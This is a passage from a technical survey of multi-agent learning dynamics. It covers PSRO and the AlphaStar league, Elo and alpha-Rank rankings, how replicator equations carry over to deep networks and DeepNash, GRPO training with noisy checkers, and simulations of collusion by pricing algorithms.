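Suppose A, B and C are the only possible agents and the process starts with B. The best response to B is A. The solution of the game between A and B is A alone, and the best response to A is C. With all three agents in the table, the solution mixes A, B and C with weights of one third, one sixth and one half, and no agent can gain against this mixture. If each new agent trained only against the latest one, the process would cycle through B, A and C forever.

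PSRO builds on the Double Oracle algorithm, which uses exact best responses. In a finite game, Double Oracle eventually finds an equilibrium, at worst after adding every strategy. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) tested Double Oracle on games with ten strategies. The algorithm needed few rounds when the strategies had a clear order of strength, and more when one strategy created cycles, because the equilibrium then mixed more strategies. In PSRO, if a new agent fails to improve on the existing ones, the agents may have reached an equilibrium, or the new agent's training may have failed.

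### Capture the Flag and the AlphaStar league

Two DeepMind projects from 2019 trained populations of agents in complex video games. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg's team trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams. Each agent played with and against others of similar skill in the population, so it had to cope with many different teammates and opponents. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and PBT copied and perturbed these rewards along with other settings. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

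The AlphaStar league, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al.), addressed cycles more directly. An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat an earlier strategy, which then becomes effective again. The league therefore kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents. Its main agents played more often against the copies that beat them most. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of human players on the game's official ladder.

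Omidshafiei and colleagues found that payoffs among AlphaStar agents, like those among versions of the Go program AlphaGo, largely follow a ranking by strength. Agents that played simulated soccer had more complicated relationships. Even where there is an overall ranking, agents of similar strength can still form cycles, and these are the opponents that matter most late in training. The results depend on which agents are in the data.

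### Opponent pools for language models

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters against a pool of three other models. A fourth model judged which of two answers was better, and a win earned a reward of 1. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against the others in its group. The system gave each model an Elo rating, a measure of strength from chess, and chose an opponent with probability proportional to

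e^(−|rating difference|/T),

where T again acts as a temperature. The model started at 1,350 and its opponents at 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000. With T = 200, it initially met the weakest of them 79 percent of the time and moved on to stronger ones as its rating rose.

After 500 steps of training against the pool, the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark had risen from 33.35 to 51.18 percent, but training against a single well-chosen opponent produced the same figure. When the benchmark corrected for answer length, the pool-trained model scored higher, at 38.03 percent compared with 35.55. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell between steps 300 and 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a decline in its main opponent. But they had generated all the opponents' answers in advance, so no opponent could get worse during training. The figures they cite for the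 decline are from a separate model trained against that opponent alone.

Because the opponents never learn, this is closer to single-agent training with a changing mix of tasks than to the coevolution the paper describes. Elo ratings also can't represent cycles. If A beats B 80 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, ratings that match these results predict that A beats C about 90 percent of the time. In the three-agent example, A beats C only 40 percent of the time.

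## Ranking agents with alpha-Rank

Researchers commonly rank agents with Elo ratings, which give each agent one number based on its results against the others. An agent rated d points above its opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average. As discussed in the previous section, these ratings can't represent cycles, such as the one where A beats B 80 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 60 percent. The ratings that best fit these results put B and C level, with A about 70 points above them. They predict that A beats C 60 percent of the time, but C actually beats A that often.

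The ratings also depend on which other agents take part. If we add an exact copy of B and have every pair of agents play equally often, A's lead over C grows to about 145 points, although neither has changed.

A Nash equilibrium of the empirical game can express cycles, but no fast algorithm is known for finding one in games that are not zero-sum. A game can also have several equilibria, as the Stag Hunt does. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking agents by how long evolving populations would keep using them.

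### From rare mutants to a ranking

Alpha-Rank starts with the payoff table of an empirical game. Each player's role gets a population of m individuals, and everyone in a population initially uses the same agent. A profile lists the agent that each population uses. The method then works as follows:

1. One individual in one population switches to another agent at random. This individual is the mutant.
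2. Members of that population copy one another by the Fermi rule until either everyone uses the new agent or nobody does.
3. The probability that the mutant takes over, called its fixation probability, determines how often the populations move from the old profile to the new one. These moves form a Markov chain over all profiles.
4. The chain's stationary distribution gives the share of time that the populations spend in each profile in the long run. These shares are the scores.

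Mutations are so rare that each one either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. A population therefore never contains more than two kinds of agent, and all the other populations are uniform, so the payoffs can be read directly from the table.

Let Δ be the mutant's payoff minus the resident's, and let λ be the intensity of selection in the Fermi rule. (Omidshafiei and colleagues write α for this intensity, which gives the method its name.) Whenever the number of mutants changes, a fall is r = e^(−λΔ) times as likely as a rise. The probability that one mutant becomes m before it becomes none is

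ρ = 1/(1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)) = (1 − e^(−λΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mλΔ)).

If the payoffs are equal, ρ is 1/m, because every individual is equally likely to be the one whose agent spreads.

In a symmetric two-player game, the method can use a single population. Δ is then what the mutant earns against a resident minus what the resident earns against the mutant. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this difference is 2. With m = 50 and λ = 0.1, a paper mutant takes over a population of rock players with probability

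(1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−10)) ≈ 0.18,

about nine times the neutral value of 1/50. A scissors mutant succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. The population therefore moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and spends a third of its time at each.

### What high intensity selects

The better-response graph of a game has one node for each profile of pure actions. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can make the change without lowering its payoff. A sink component is a group of profiles that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. A Markov-Conley chain is a random walk inside a sink component. It follows every strictly improving arrow with the same probability, and arrows that leave the player's payoff unchanged with a smaller probability.

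Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that alpha-Rank's chain converges to this random walk as the intensity goes to infinity. In this limit, better mutants always take over, worse ones never do, and equally good ones do so with probability 1/m, so only the sign of the payoff difference matters.

The next table applies the two-population version to the three games from the first section, with m = 50 and λ = 0.1.

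| Game | Sink components | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect | both defect 98.5% |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt stag; both hunt hare | hare 99.3%, stag 0.7% |
| Matching Pennies | all four profiles | 25% each |

The Stag Hunt shows how alpha-Rank selects among several sinks. A mutant who abandons mutual stag hunting loses 1, while one who abandons mutual hare hunting loses 2, so the populations leave stag more easily. The ratio of stag's share to hare's is e^(−λ(m−1)), which tends to zero as the intensity λ grows. Alpha-Rank therefore selects the same equilibrium as softmax Q-learners who slowly reduce exploration.

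At infinite intensity the populations can't leave either sink, and the ranking is no longer unique. Computers run into this problem at finite intensities. In this example, e^(mλ) exceeds the largest double-precision number once λ is above about 14.

A second theorem connects the method to differential equations. In a very large population, the share of mutants follows the equation derived earlier for the Fermi rule, with Δ in place of the payoff gap g. The equation applies only to the edges of the policy space, where one population is switching between two agents and every other population is uniform.

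In the single-population version, even an edge can differ from the replicator equation. A hare hunter earns 3 against a stag hunter, who earns 1, so Δ always favours hare. Under the replicator equation, stag hunters also meet one another, so stag spreads from any share above 2/3. This difference doesn't arise when the payoffs are win rates. Two agents' win rates against each other add up to 100 percent, so the payoff gap between them is the same whatever their shares.

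### Rankings of Go, chess, soccer and poker agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to agents from earlier projects.

| Agents | States in the chain | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo variants | 7 | 1.00 |
| AlphaZero chess snapshots | 56 | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19 |
| Simulated soccer agents (MuJoCo) | 10 | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16 |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 64 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12 |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 256 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |
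| Leduc poker, two players | 9 | 1.00 |

The AlphaGo variants used different combinations of simulated games, a value network and a policy network. Alpha-Rank gave the entire score to the version with all three, and the graph contained no cycles, so the ranking provided little information beyond an ordinary rating.

The chess agents were copies of AlphaZero saved during training. The last copy, saved 99.4 percent of the way through, ranked first. A copy from 86.4 percent ranked fifth with a score of 0.05, ahead of copies from 88.8, 90.3 and 93.3 percent. Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared the scores with the Nash equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, which is unique in two-player zero-sum games. Both methods gave more weight to recent copies, but they differed on some agents. A few older agents regained a positive score later in training.

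The soccer results contained many cycles, and six of the ten agents had scores above zero. The top three were the same three agents that made up the original soccer study's top group.

In the poker games, alpha-Rank scores combinations of agents, one for each player. The Kuhn poker agents came from successive rounds of fictitious play, in which each new agent is an approximate best response to an even mixture of the earlier ones. The combination of every player's latest agent ranked second with three players and fifth with four. The Leduc poker agents came from the first three rounds of PSRO. The pair labelled (0, 0) received the whole score, which agrees with an earlier analysis based on the replicator equation.

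These rankings are plausible, but that is only a weak test of the method. The experiments don't check whether the scores predict any later outcome, such as which agents would survive if the populations actually evolved.

### Intensity and measurement error

Users have to choose λ. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. The next table shows this procedure for A, B and C with m = 50, using win rates between 0 and 1 as payoffs. The last column shows A's score if A and C play only 25 games and A happens to win 13 of them.

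| λ | A | B | C | A after 13 wins in 25 games against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 22% | 29% | 65% |
| 1 | 51% | 21% | 28% | 97% |
| 10 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The three-way tie that the method is meant to find appears only when λ is much higher than 1. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the ranking seems to have settled with A in first place. A leads at moderate intensity because its loss to C is narrower than the others' losses, so A's population takes longest to replace. The Nash equilibrium instead gives C the largest share.

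A version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which some wins are worth more than others shows the same pattern. In equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors are played with probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that alpha-Rank ranks paper highest at intermediate intensities but gives each action a score of one third at high ones. They regard the tie as correct, because a mutant can replace any of the three populations. However, the tie no longer reflects the difference in what wins are worth.

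High intensity also makes the method very sensitive to measurement error. If A appears to beat C, however narrowly, the cycle disappears, A becomes the only sink, and its score jumps from 33 to 100 percent. Over 25 games, A has a 15 percent chance of winning more often than C, as the previous section showed. The 56 chess agents form 1,540 pairs, many of them neighbouring copies that probably play at nearly the same strength. An error between two weak agents may do no harm, but one near the top can add or remove a sink.

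A lower intensity makes the jump less sharp, as the first row of the table shows, but brings back the dependence on λ. It would therefore be sensible to resample the recorded games, recompute the ranking many times and report how much it varies.

### Copies of the same agent

Alpha-Rank was designed to handle cycles, but it doesn't solve Elo's problem with copies. Suppose a second scissors player with identical payoffs joins Rock-Paper-Scissors. At high intensity, the scores become:

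| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Second scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Copy that narrowly beats the original | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Rock now ranks first on its own. Mutants are chosen at random from the list of agents, so a population of paper players meets scissors mutants twice as often and is replaced twice as fast. This helps rock because paper is the only agent that beats it. With k identical copies of scissors, rock's score is k/(2k + 1), which approaches one half as k grows, while paper's score falls towards zero. If the added scissors agent is even slightly better than the original, it gets three times the original's score.

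The Nash equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly avoids this problem. It still gives rock and paper one third each and divides the remaining third between the two scissors players.

Copies matter for any leaderboard that lets developers enter several versions of one system. The same calculation would apply to language models, with the rate at which a judge prefers one model's answers to another's as the payoff. A developer could raise one model's score by entering several copies of a second model that beats the first one's main rival. Choosing mutants first by family and then by version would reduce the effect, but someone would have to decide which models belong to the same family.

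### Many players and games with states

With N players and k agents for each, the table has kᴺ profiles. Ten players with five agents each produce almost 10 million profiles, and each profile may need many simulated games. Most entries in the chain's transition matrix are zero because only one population changes at a time. With six players and four agents each, for example, the chain can move from any profile to only 19 of the 4,096 profiles, including the same one. Omidshafiei and colleagues show that the ranking takes at most cubic time in the number of profiles, and therefore call the method tractable.

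Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, object that this measures running time against the size of a table that is itself exponentially large. If the input is just a list of agents and a simulator, the running time grows exponentially with the number of players. They also conjecture that finding the top profile is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. They argue that checking a proposed winner seems to require solving the whole problem, which makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

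Their own version estimates the stationary distribution by stochastic optimisation, without storing the full matrix, and can stop once the estimate is precise enough. It also adds strategies only as needed, as Double Oracle does. On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it ran about 1,000 times faster. The largest experiment covered 2²⁵ (about 33 million) profiles, as many as 25 players with two strategies each would produce. The worst case remains about as slow as before.

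*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* first reduces games with states to empirical games. Its test case is a random version of graph colouring, in which agents work together to give neighbouring nodes different colours. The paper defines several styles of play, trains a deep Q-network for each, and simulates every combination. Alpha-Rank then ranks the combinations. The ranking is meant to help choose a policy for an agent that must work with people or programs whose habits formed separately.

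The reduction averages each style's results over the states, so the ranking doesn't show whether a style does well in some situations and badly in others. The ranking also depends on training, because a network that learned its assigned style poorly makes that style look weaker than it is.

### Whether sinks match the replicator's attractors

The case for alpha-Rank rests partly on the claim that sink components show where the replicator dynamics end up. Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every asymptotically stable sink chain component contains at least one sink component of the graph. A sink chain component is a set of states that the replicator dynamics, with arbitrarily small jumps, can move around in but never leave. They didn't prove that asymptotically stable sink chain components always exist, or that each contains only one sink component.

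Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that sink chain components exist in every game. Each one contains a sink of the graph and that sink's *content*, which is the set of all mixed policies that give positive probability only to profiles in the sink. They conjectured that sinks and sink chain components always correspond one to one, which would have greatly strengthened the case for alpha-Rank. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves an exact match in two-player zero-sum games, where the content of the graph's sink is the only sink chain component. This covers two-player games between agents when the payoffs are win rates, as in Go and chess.

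*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproves the general conjecture with two-player and three-player counterexamples. One is a two-player game with two sinks but only one attractor. Alpha-Rank could give nearly all the score to one of these sinks, although they aren't separate outcomes under the replicator dynamics.

The counterexamples use the fact that arrows in the graph change one player's action at a time, while learners change their policies together. In the Stag Hunt, if one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, either could gain by switching alone, so the graph has one arrow to mutual stag and another to mutual hare. But on one replicator path, both players switch gradually and approach the mixed equilibrium, where every combination of actions occurs, including the one with the roles reversed. Suppose this game is part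 of a larger one whose sink contains the first three combinations but not the reversed one. The path then leaves the sink's content, so the content can't be an attractor.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, extend this line of work to follow-the-regularized-leader. They prove that the pure profiles in any asymptotically stable set must be closed under better replies, so no arrow leads out of the set. The converse holds for sets formed by restricting each player to some of its actions, but not in general. They construct a three-player game in which learners drift away from a closed set even if they start arbitrarily close to it. They also give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees stability, but checking it requires more than the direction of the arrows.

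Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that a sink consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics, whatever the size of the payoff differences along it. One example is Lloyd Shapley's famous 1964 game, in which each player has three actions and the only sink is a cycle of six profiles.

Even there, alpha-Rank's scores don't describe how learners spend their time. At high intensity, each of the six profiles scores one sixth. Under the replicator equation, the players stay longer near each profile with every round of the cycle, and their average policies never settle. The theorems about sinks concern which profiles can last, so they don't justify the order of the scores within a sink.

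## Whether the correspondences hold for deep networks and language models

The derivations so far assume that an agent stores a separate number for each action, or for each action in each state. Reinforcing one action then affects the others only because the probabilities must sum to 1. A neural network instead computes all its logits from shared parameters (a form of function approximation), so training on one action also changes the logits of other actions, including actions in situations the agent hasn't encountered.

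### How shared parameters couple actions

NeuRD follows the replicator equation when each logit is its own parameter. When logits share parameters, small NeuRD steps change them at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(uⱼ − ū), where Kᵢⱼ = ∇zᵢ · ∇zⱼ.

The number Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step that raises logit j also raises logit i. As in the derivation for Q-learning, the policy then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [dzᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dzⱼ/dt].

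If K is the identity matrix, this is the replicator equation. Otherwise, an action's growth also depends on payoffs of actions that share parameters with it.

In the earlier example, three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and payoffs 8, 7 and 0. Suppose the actions that earn 7 and 0 have a feature in common, so each of their logits is the sum of its own parameter and a shared one. The diagonal entries of K are then 1, 2 and 2, and the entry that links these two actions is 1. The probability of the action that earns 7 grows at a rate of 0.16 under the replicator equation, but falls at a rate of 0.49 with the shared parameter. It falls because the action that earns 0 lowers the shared parameter, which also lowers the logit of the action that earns 7.

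The same thing happens across situations. Suppose one network plays the Stag Hunt with a partner who always hunts stag and the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner who always cooperates. The payoff gap between each action and its alternative is 1 for hunting stag and −2 for cooperating. Let the log-odds of each of these actions be the sum of a shared parameter and one specific to the game, and let each parameter change at a rate equal to the sum of the payoff gaps for the actions it affects. The stag parameter rises at rate 1 while the shared parameter falls at rate 1, so the network's probability of hunting stag stays constant, although stag always earns more.

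In a real network, K also changes during training. Two networks with identical policies can have different values of K, and the same rewards can then change their policies differently, so an equation in the policies alone can't predict how they will change. Stochastic approximation theory still applies to the parameters, but the resulting equation may have millions of variables.

### What practical training adds

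Deep learning methods also break assumptions that have nothing to do with shared parameters.

| Feature | Effect | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Large steps | policies overshoot the path of the equation | the step size tends to zero |
| Clipping | a reward stops counting once a probability has moved far enough | changes are proportional to rewards |
| Momentum | each step averages recent gradients | the expected change depends only on the current state |
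| Sampling noise | a few samples replace an average | many small updates average out the noise |
| Stale critic | value estimates lag behind the policies | the critic adjusts before the policies move |

These features matter most when the equation predicts cycles, because small errors then accumulate. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, the optimizer averages gradients that are, on average, nine steps old. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, this delay makes the squared distance from even play grow about 19 times as fast as without momentum.

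Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared several learners with the replicator flow in games with two actions per player. Without neural networks, Q-learning and policy gradient stayed close to the flow when learning rates were small. Deep Q-networks with softmax exploration mostly ended near the predicted outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though some starting points led elsewhere. In Matching Pennies, their cycles expanded. With ε-greedy exploration instead, the networks settled at one of two points in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

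The paper reports a positive Lyapunov exponent of 0.039 for Matching Pennies, which means nearby trajectories separate over time. Under the paper's criteria this is evidence of chaos, but the paper describes the behaviour as cyclical. Training noise also separates nearby trajectories, so the exponent alone doesn't show whether the behaviour is chaotic or cyclical.

### DeepNash

The correspondence is more useful when designers start from the equation and build an algorithm around it. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and sees where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. Each player has about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements. Their agent, DeepNash, learns by playing against itself, using an algorithm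 called Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that they penalise departures from a fixed anchor policy.
2. Let the policies follow the replicator dynamics in the changed game until they settle.
3. Use the resulting policies as the new anchor.

If a player chooses an action with probability x and the anchor chooses it with probability c, the player's reward changes by −η ln(x/c). The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. With two actions, the log-odds ℓ of the first action change at rate

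g − η(ℓ − ℓ_anchor).

When the anchor is even play, this is the equation for softmax Q-learning with η as the temperature.

The convergence argument uses the KL divergence from the rest point x* of the changed game to the current policy x, summed over both players. Call this sum H. On the loops of ordinary Matching Pennies, the same sum, measured from even play, stays constant. In the changed game the payoff terms still cancel, and the penalty leaves

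dH/dt = −η Σ [KL(x*‖x) + KL(x‖x*)],

where the sum again covers both players. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the rest point, so H shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt).

The rest point is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the anchor has to move. When the anchor and the rest point coincide, the penalty is zero, leaving only the original payoffs. The paper's example is Matching Pennies with payoffs of ±1, η = 0.2 and an anchor that plays heads 99.9 percent of the time for both players. The policies settle at 89.6 percent heads for the player who wants to match and 26.3 percent for the other. Using these policies as the next anchors gives 47 and 39 percent, and repeating the step gives 48 and 50 percent. Near the equilibrium, each new anchor is about five times closer to it than the last. R-NaD therefore removes the bias without lowering η.

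*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the recurrence results for regularized learning to sequential games with hidden information. It also showed how adding a reward term could produce convergence in these games.

In DeepNash, a deep network replaces the exact policies. A critic estimates the values, NeuRD updates the policy, and the anchor changes after a fixed number of training steps, whether or not the policies have settled. The softmax gives every move some probability, which caused occasional blunders, so DeepNash also uses fine-tuning and filters to remove very unlikely moves and clear mistakes.

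DeepNash won over 97 percent of its games against existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon platform and won 42, which put it third in both the annual and the all-time rankings. It did not search ahead during play.

These results show that an algorithm derived from the replicator equation can work at a very large scale, but not that the network follows the equation or reaches an equilibrium. The proof covers exact dynamics, while the tested agent also relied on approximate values and filters. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring how much a best response could gain, because the reward curve can be flat whether policies have converged or are cycling. In Stratego, computing a best response is intractable, and win rates against particular opponents can't replace that measurement.

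### How GRPO selects among answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a language model on prompts whose answers a program or another model can score. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of G answers.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
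4. It raises or lowers the probabilities of the answer's tokens in proportion to this advantage.

GRPO, unlike actor-critic methods, needs no critic. If two of the eight answers in a group are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that gives every token in an answer the same advantage but applies clipping to each token separately.

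*Rate or Fate?* simplifies this process by grouping the possible answers to one prompt into types, such as different ways of solving a problem. Each type has its own logit, and all correct types have the same expected reward, as do all wrong types. Let xᵢ be the probability of type i and Aᵢ its average advantage. Since the advantages average to zero, the softmax policy gradient changes each logit at rate xᵢAᵢ, and therefore

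dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [xᵢAᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ(xⱼAⱼ)].

This is the replicator equation with xᵢAᵢ as the fitness instead of Aᵢ. The extra xᵢ is the softmax factor that slows ordinary policy gradients.

Let p be the total probability of wrong answers. Summing the equation over the wrong types gives, for a perfect checker,

dp/dt = −C[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

Here C is the sum of the squared shares of the correct types among correct answers and the squared shares of the wrong types among wrong answers. With one correct type and one wrong type, C = 2. The probability of a correct answer then takes 9.8 units of time to rise from 1 to 50 percent, compared with 4.6 under the replicator equation and 54 under the softmax policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO recovers much of the lost speed because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when correct answers are rare.

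That figure assumes very large groups. When 1 percent of answers are correct, the formula gives a correct answer an advantage of about 9.9. In a group of eight, a single correct answer has an advantage of only about 2.6, and 92 percent of such groups contain no correct answer. *Rate or Fate?* compares the randomness of small groups to genetic drift, the chance variation in which types survive in a small population.

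The softmax factor also reduces variety among correct answers that receive the same reward. Under the replicator equation, types with the same reward keep their relative shares. Under GRPO, the more common of two correct types becomes even more common relative to the other. If it starts with 60 percent of the correct answers and there is one wrong type, it makes up 83 percent of the correct answers by the time the error rate has fallen from 50 to 1 percent. Among wrong types, the shares become more equal instead.

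### Errors in the checker

A checker may accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Let J be the probability that it accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The equation becomes

dp/dt = −(J/σ)·C·[p(1 − p)]²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the average change is zero. The factor J/σ multiplies every type's motion equally, so for positive J, errors change how fast the probabilities move but not the path they take. This is the "rate, not fate" claim.

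The paper tested the claim by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. It used about 10,000 problems, groups of eight answers and five runs per setting, and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of separate validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 training steps.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
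|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The formula also helps explain why the two settings with J = 0.3 differ. At the initial success rate, a checker that accepts no wrong answers produces rewards with a smaller standard deviation, which makes learning about 2.3 times as fast.

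The predicted speeds match the experiment less well. By the same calculation, learning at J = −0.1 should initially be about eight times slower than in the better of the two J = 0.3 settings, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. The paper suggests this happened because answers grew longer and hit the length limit, which gave them a reward of zero and lowered J further. The experiment also can't confirm that all runs with positive J reach the same accuracy, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped.

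Many training runs add a penalty for departing from a reference model. In the equation for p, this penalty produces the same pull as DeepNash's anchor. When J is negative, the penalty keeps correct answers from disappearing, but the model still ends up worse than the reference. Unlike DeepNash's anchor, the reference in this equation doesn't move, so the bias remains.

### What the grouping leaves out

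*Rate or Fate?* notes that the logits of the types summarise how much probability the network gives to each type, and aren't parameters of the network. Treating them as independent parameters therefore assumes a matrix K under which answers of the same type move together and answers of different types don't affect one another directly.

The predicted speed depends on this assumption. If we split every type into two equally common subtypes and give each its own logit, C and the predicted speed of learning both halve, even though the model's answers haven't changed. If every distinct text counted as its own type, C would often be close to zero. The replicator equation doesn't have this problem, because splitting a type leaves the combined share of its parts unchanged.

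Language models also build answers token by token, and different answers can begin with the same tokens. Suppose a model chooses a sound method 10 percent of the time and reaches the correct answer in 90 percent of those cases, while the other method always fails. Answers that use the sound method but end with a mistake make up 1 percent of the total and receive no reward, so their share shrinks at a rate of 0.0009 under the replicator equation for whole answers.

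If the choice of method and the choice of ending each follow their own replicator equation at full speed, the result for whole answers is the same. But the model learns about endings of the sound method only when it chooses that method. If this learning runs at 10 percent of full speed, the share of answers with a sound method and a mistaken ending grows at a rate of 0.0072, because correct answers reinforce the method that both kinds of answer use.

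This model also has no game in it, because with a fixed checker, whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the other possible answers. The group changes the size of the advantages but can't make a wrong answer better than a correct one when J is positive. The equation therefore describes selection among fixed alternatives, as in a bandit problem, and results about equilibria and cycles don't apply. Those results become relevant when several models learn against one another or when rewards depend on the group's other answers, as in the majority voting that Zhou and colleagues study.

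### Adapting within a context

A language-model agent can also change its behaviour without training, because its prompt can include a record of earlier rounds. Its weights stay the same, so no equation for weight updates applies. Its learning rule, if it has one, is the network's fixed mapping from this record to probabilities for the next action.

Different ways of using the record correspond to different models:

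- An agent that responds only to the latest round has a fixed strategy with memory. Two agents that copy each other's last action in the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate forever if both start by cooperating, with no reinforcement involved.
- An agent that compares the average payoffs of its actions and chooses through a softmax behaves like a Q-learner with shrinking steps. If it can see only a limited number of recent rounds, its steps stop shrinking.
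- An agent that estimates its opponent's policy and gives a noisy best response is using stochastic fictitious play.

A replicator model can fit the average behaviour of language-model agents without describing how they adapt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with standard payoffs, for example, an agent receives a reward of 3 only when both players cooperate. If it then cooperates more, it may be responding to the reward or to its partner's action. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the rewards while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. It would also have to account for what the language model already knows, since an agent that recognises the game may defect from the first round without having learned from play.

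The next table applies the three meanings of correspondence from the first section to these settings.

| Setting | Equal expected motion | Equal paths in a limit | Equal long-run outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with NeuRD | only if K is a multiple of the identity | small steps follow an equation that includes K | no general guarantee |
| Deep Q-networks in two-action games | not exact | partial agreement in tests | mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, not in Matching Pennies |
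| R-NaD with exact payoffs | yes, in the changed game | yes, in the changed game | Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games |
| DeepNash | approximate | not proved | strong play, but no proof of equilibrium |
| GRPO with grouped answers | replicator form with an extra factor xᵢ | requires independent types and large groups | direction confirmed, final accuracy untested |
| Fixed weights with a record of past rounds | depends on how the network uses the record | requires each round to have a small effect | depends on the rule and the game |

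## What the dynamics predict about learned behaviour

The replicator equation and its variants make four predictions about how trained agents will act:

- Cooperation dies out in one-shot dilemmas.
- Starting points decide between a safe convention and a better one.
- Selection on relative payoff favours harming others.
- Selection without exploration removes variety.

### Cooperation in one-shot dilemmas

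Cooperation is strictly dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents without memory should learn to defect, as Cross learners with small steps do. A more realistic test is price competition, where two firms both earn more when prices are high, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated Q-learners that set prices in such a market. In the main setup, two learners chose among 15 prices, remembered both prices from the previous round, and explored by choosing a price at random with a probability that fell to zero. They measured profit gain, which is 0 percent at the one-shot equilibrium and 100 percent when the firms together earn what a monopoly would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent.

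Learners without memory earned only slightly more than the equilibrium profit, after allowing for the coarse list of prices. This agrees with the simple replicator model. The model does not cover learners with memory, because for them the previous prices act as a state.

The prediction can also fail without memory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied a dilemma in which two agents each hold 2 dollars and can either keep the money or invest it in a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by g, a number between 1 and 2, and the agents split the result equally. Investing always earns 2 − g less than keeping the money, so replicator learners would stop investing. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated Q-learners that chose at random 10 percent of the time. These learners stopped investing only when g was low. When g was high, they invested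 most of the time, with short, irregular spells of keeping the money.

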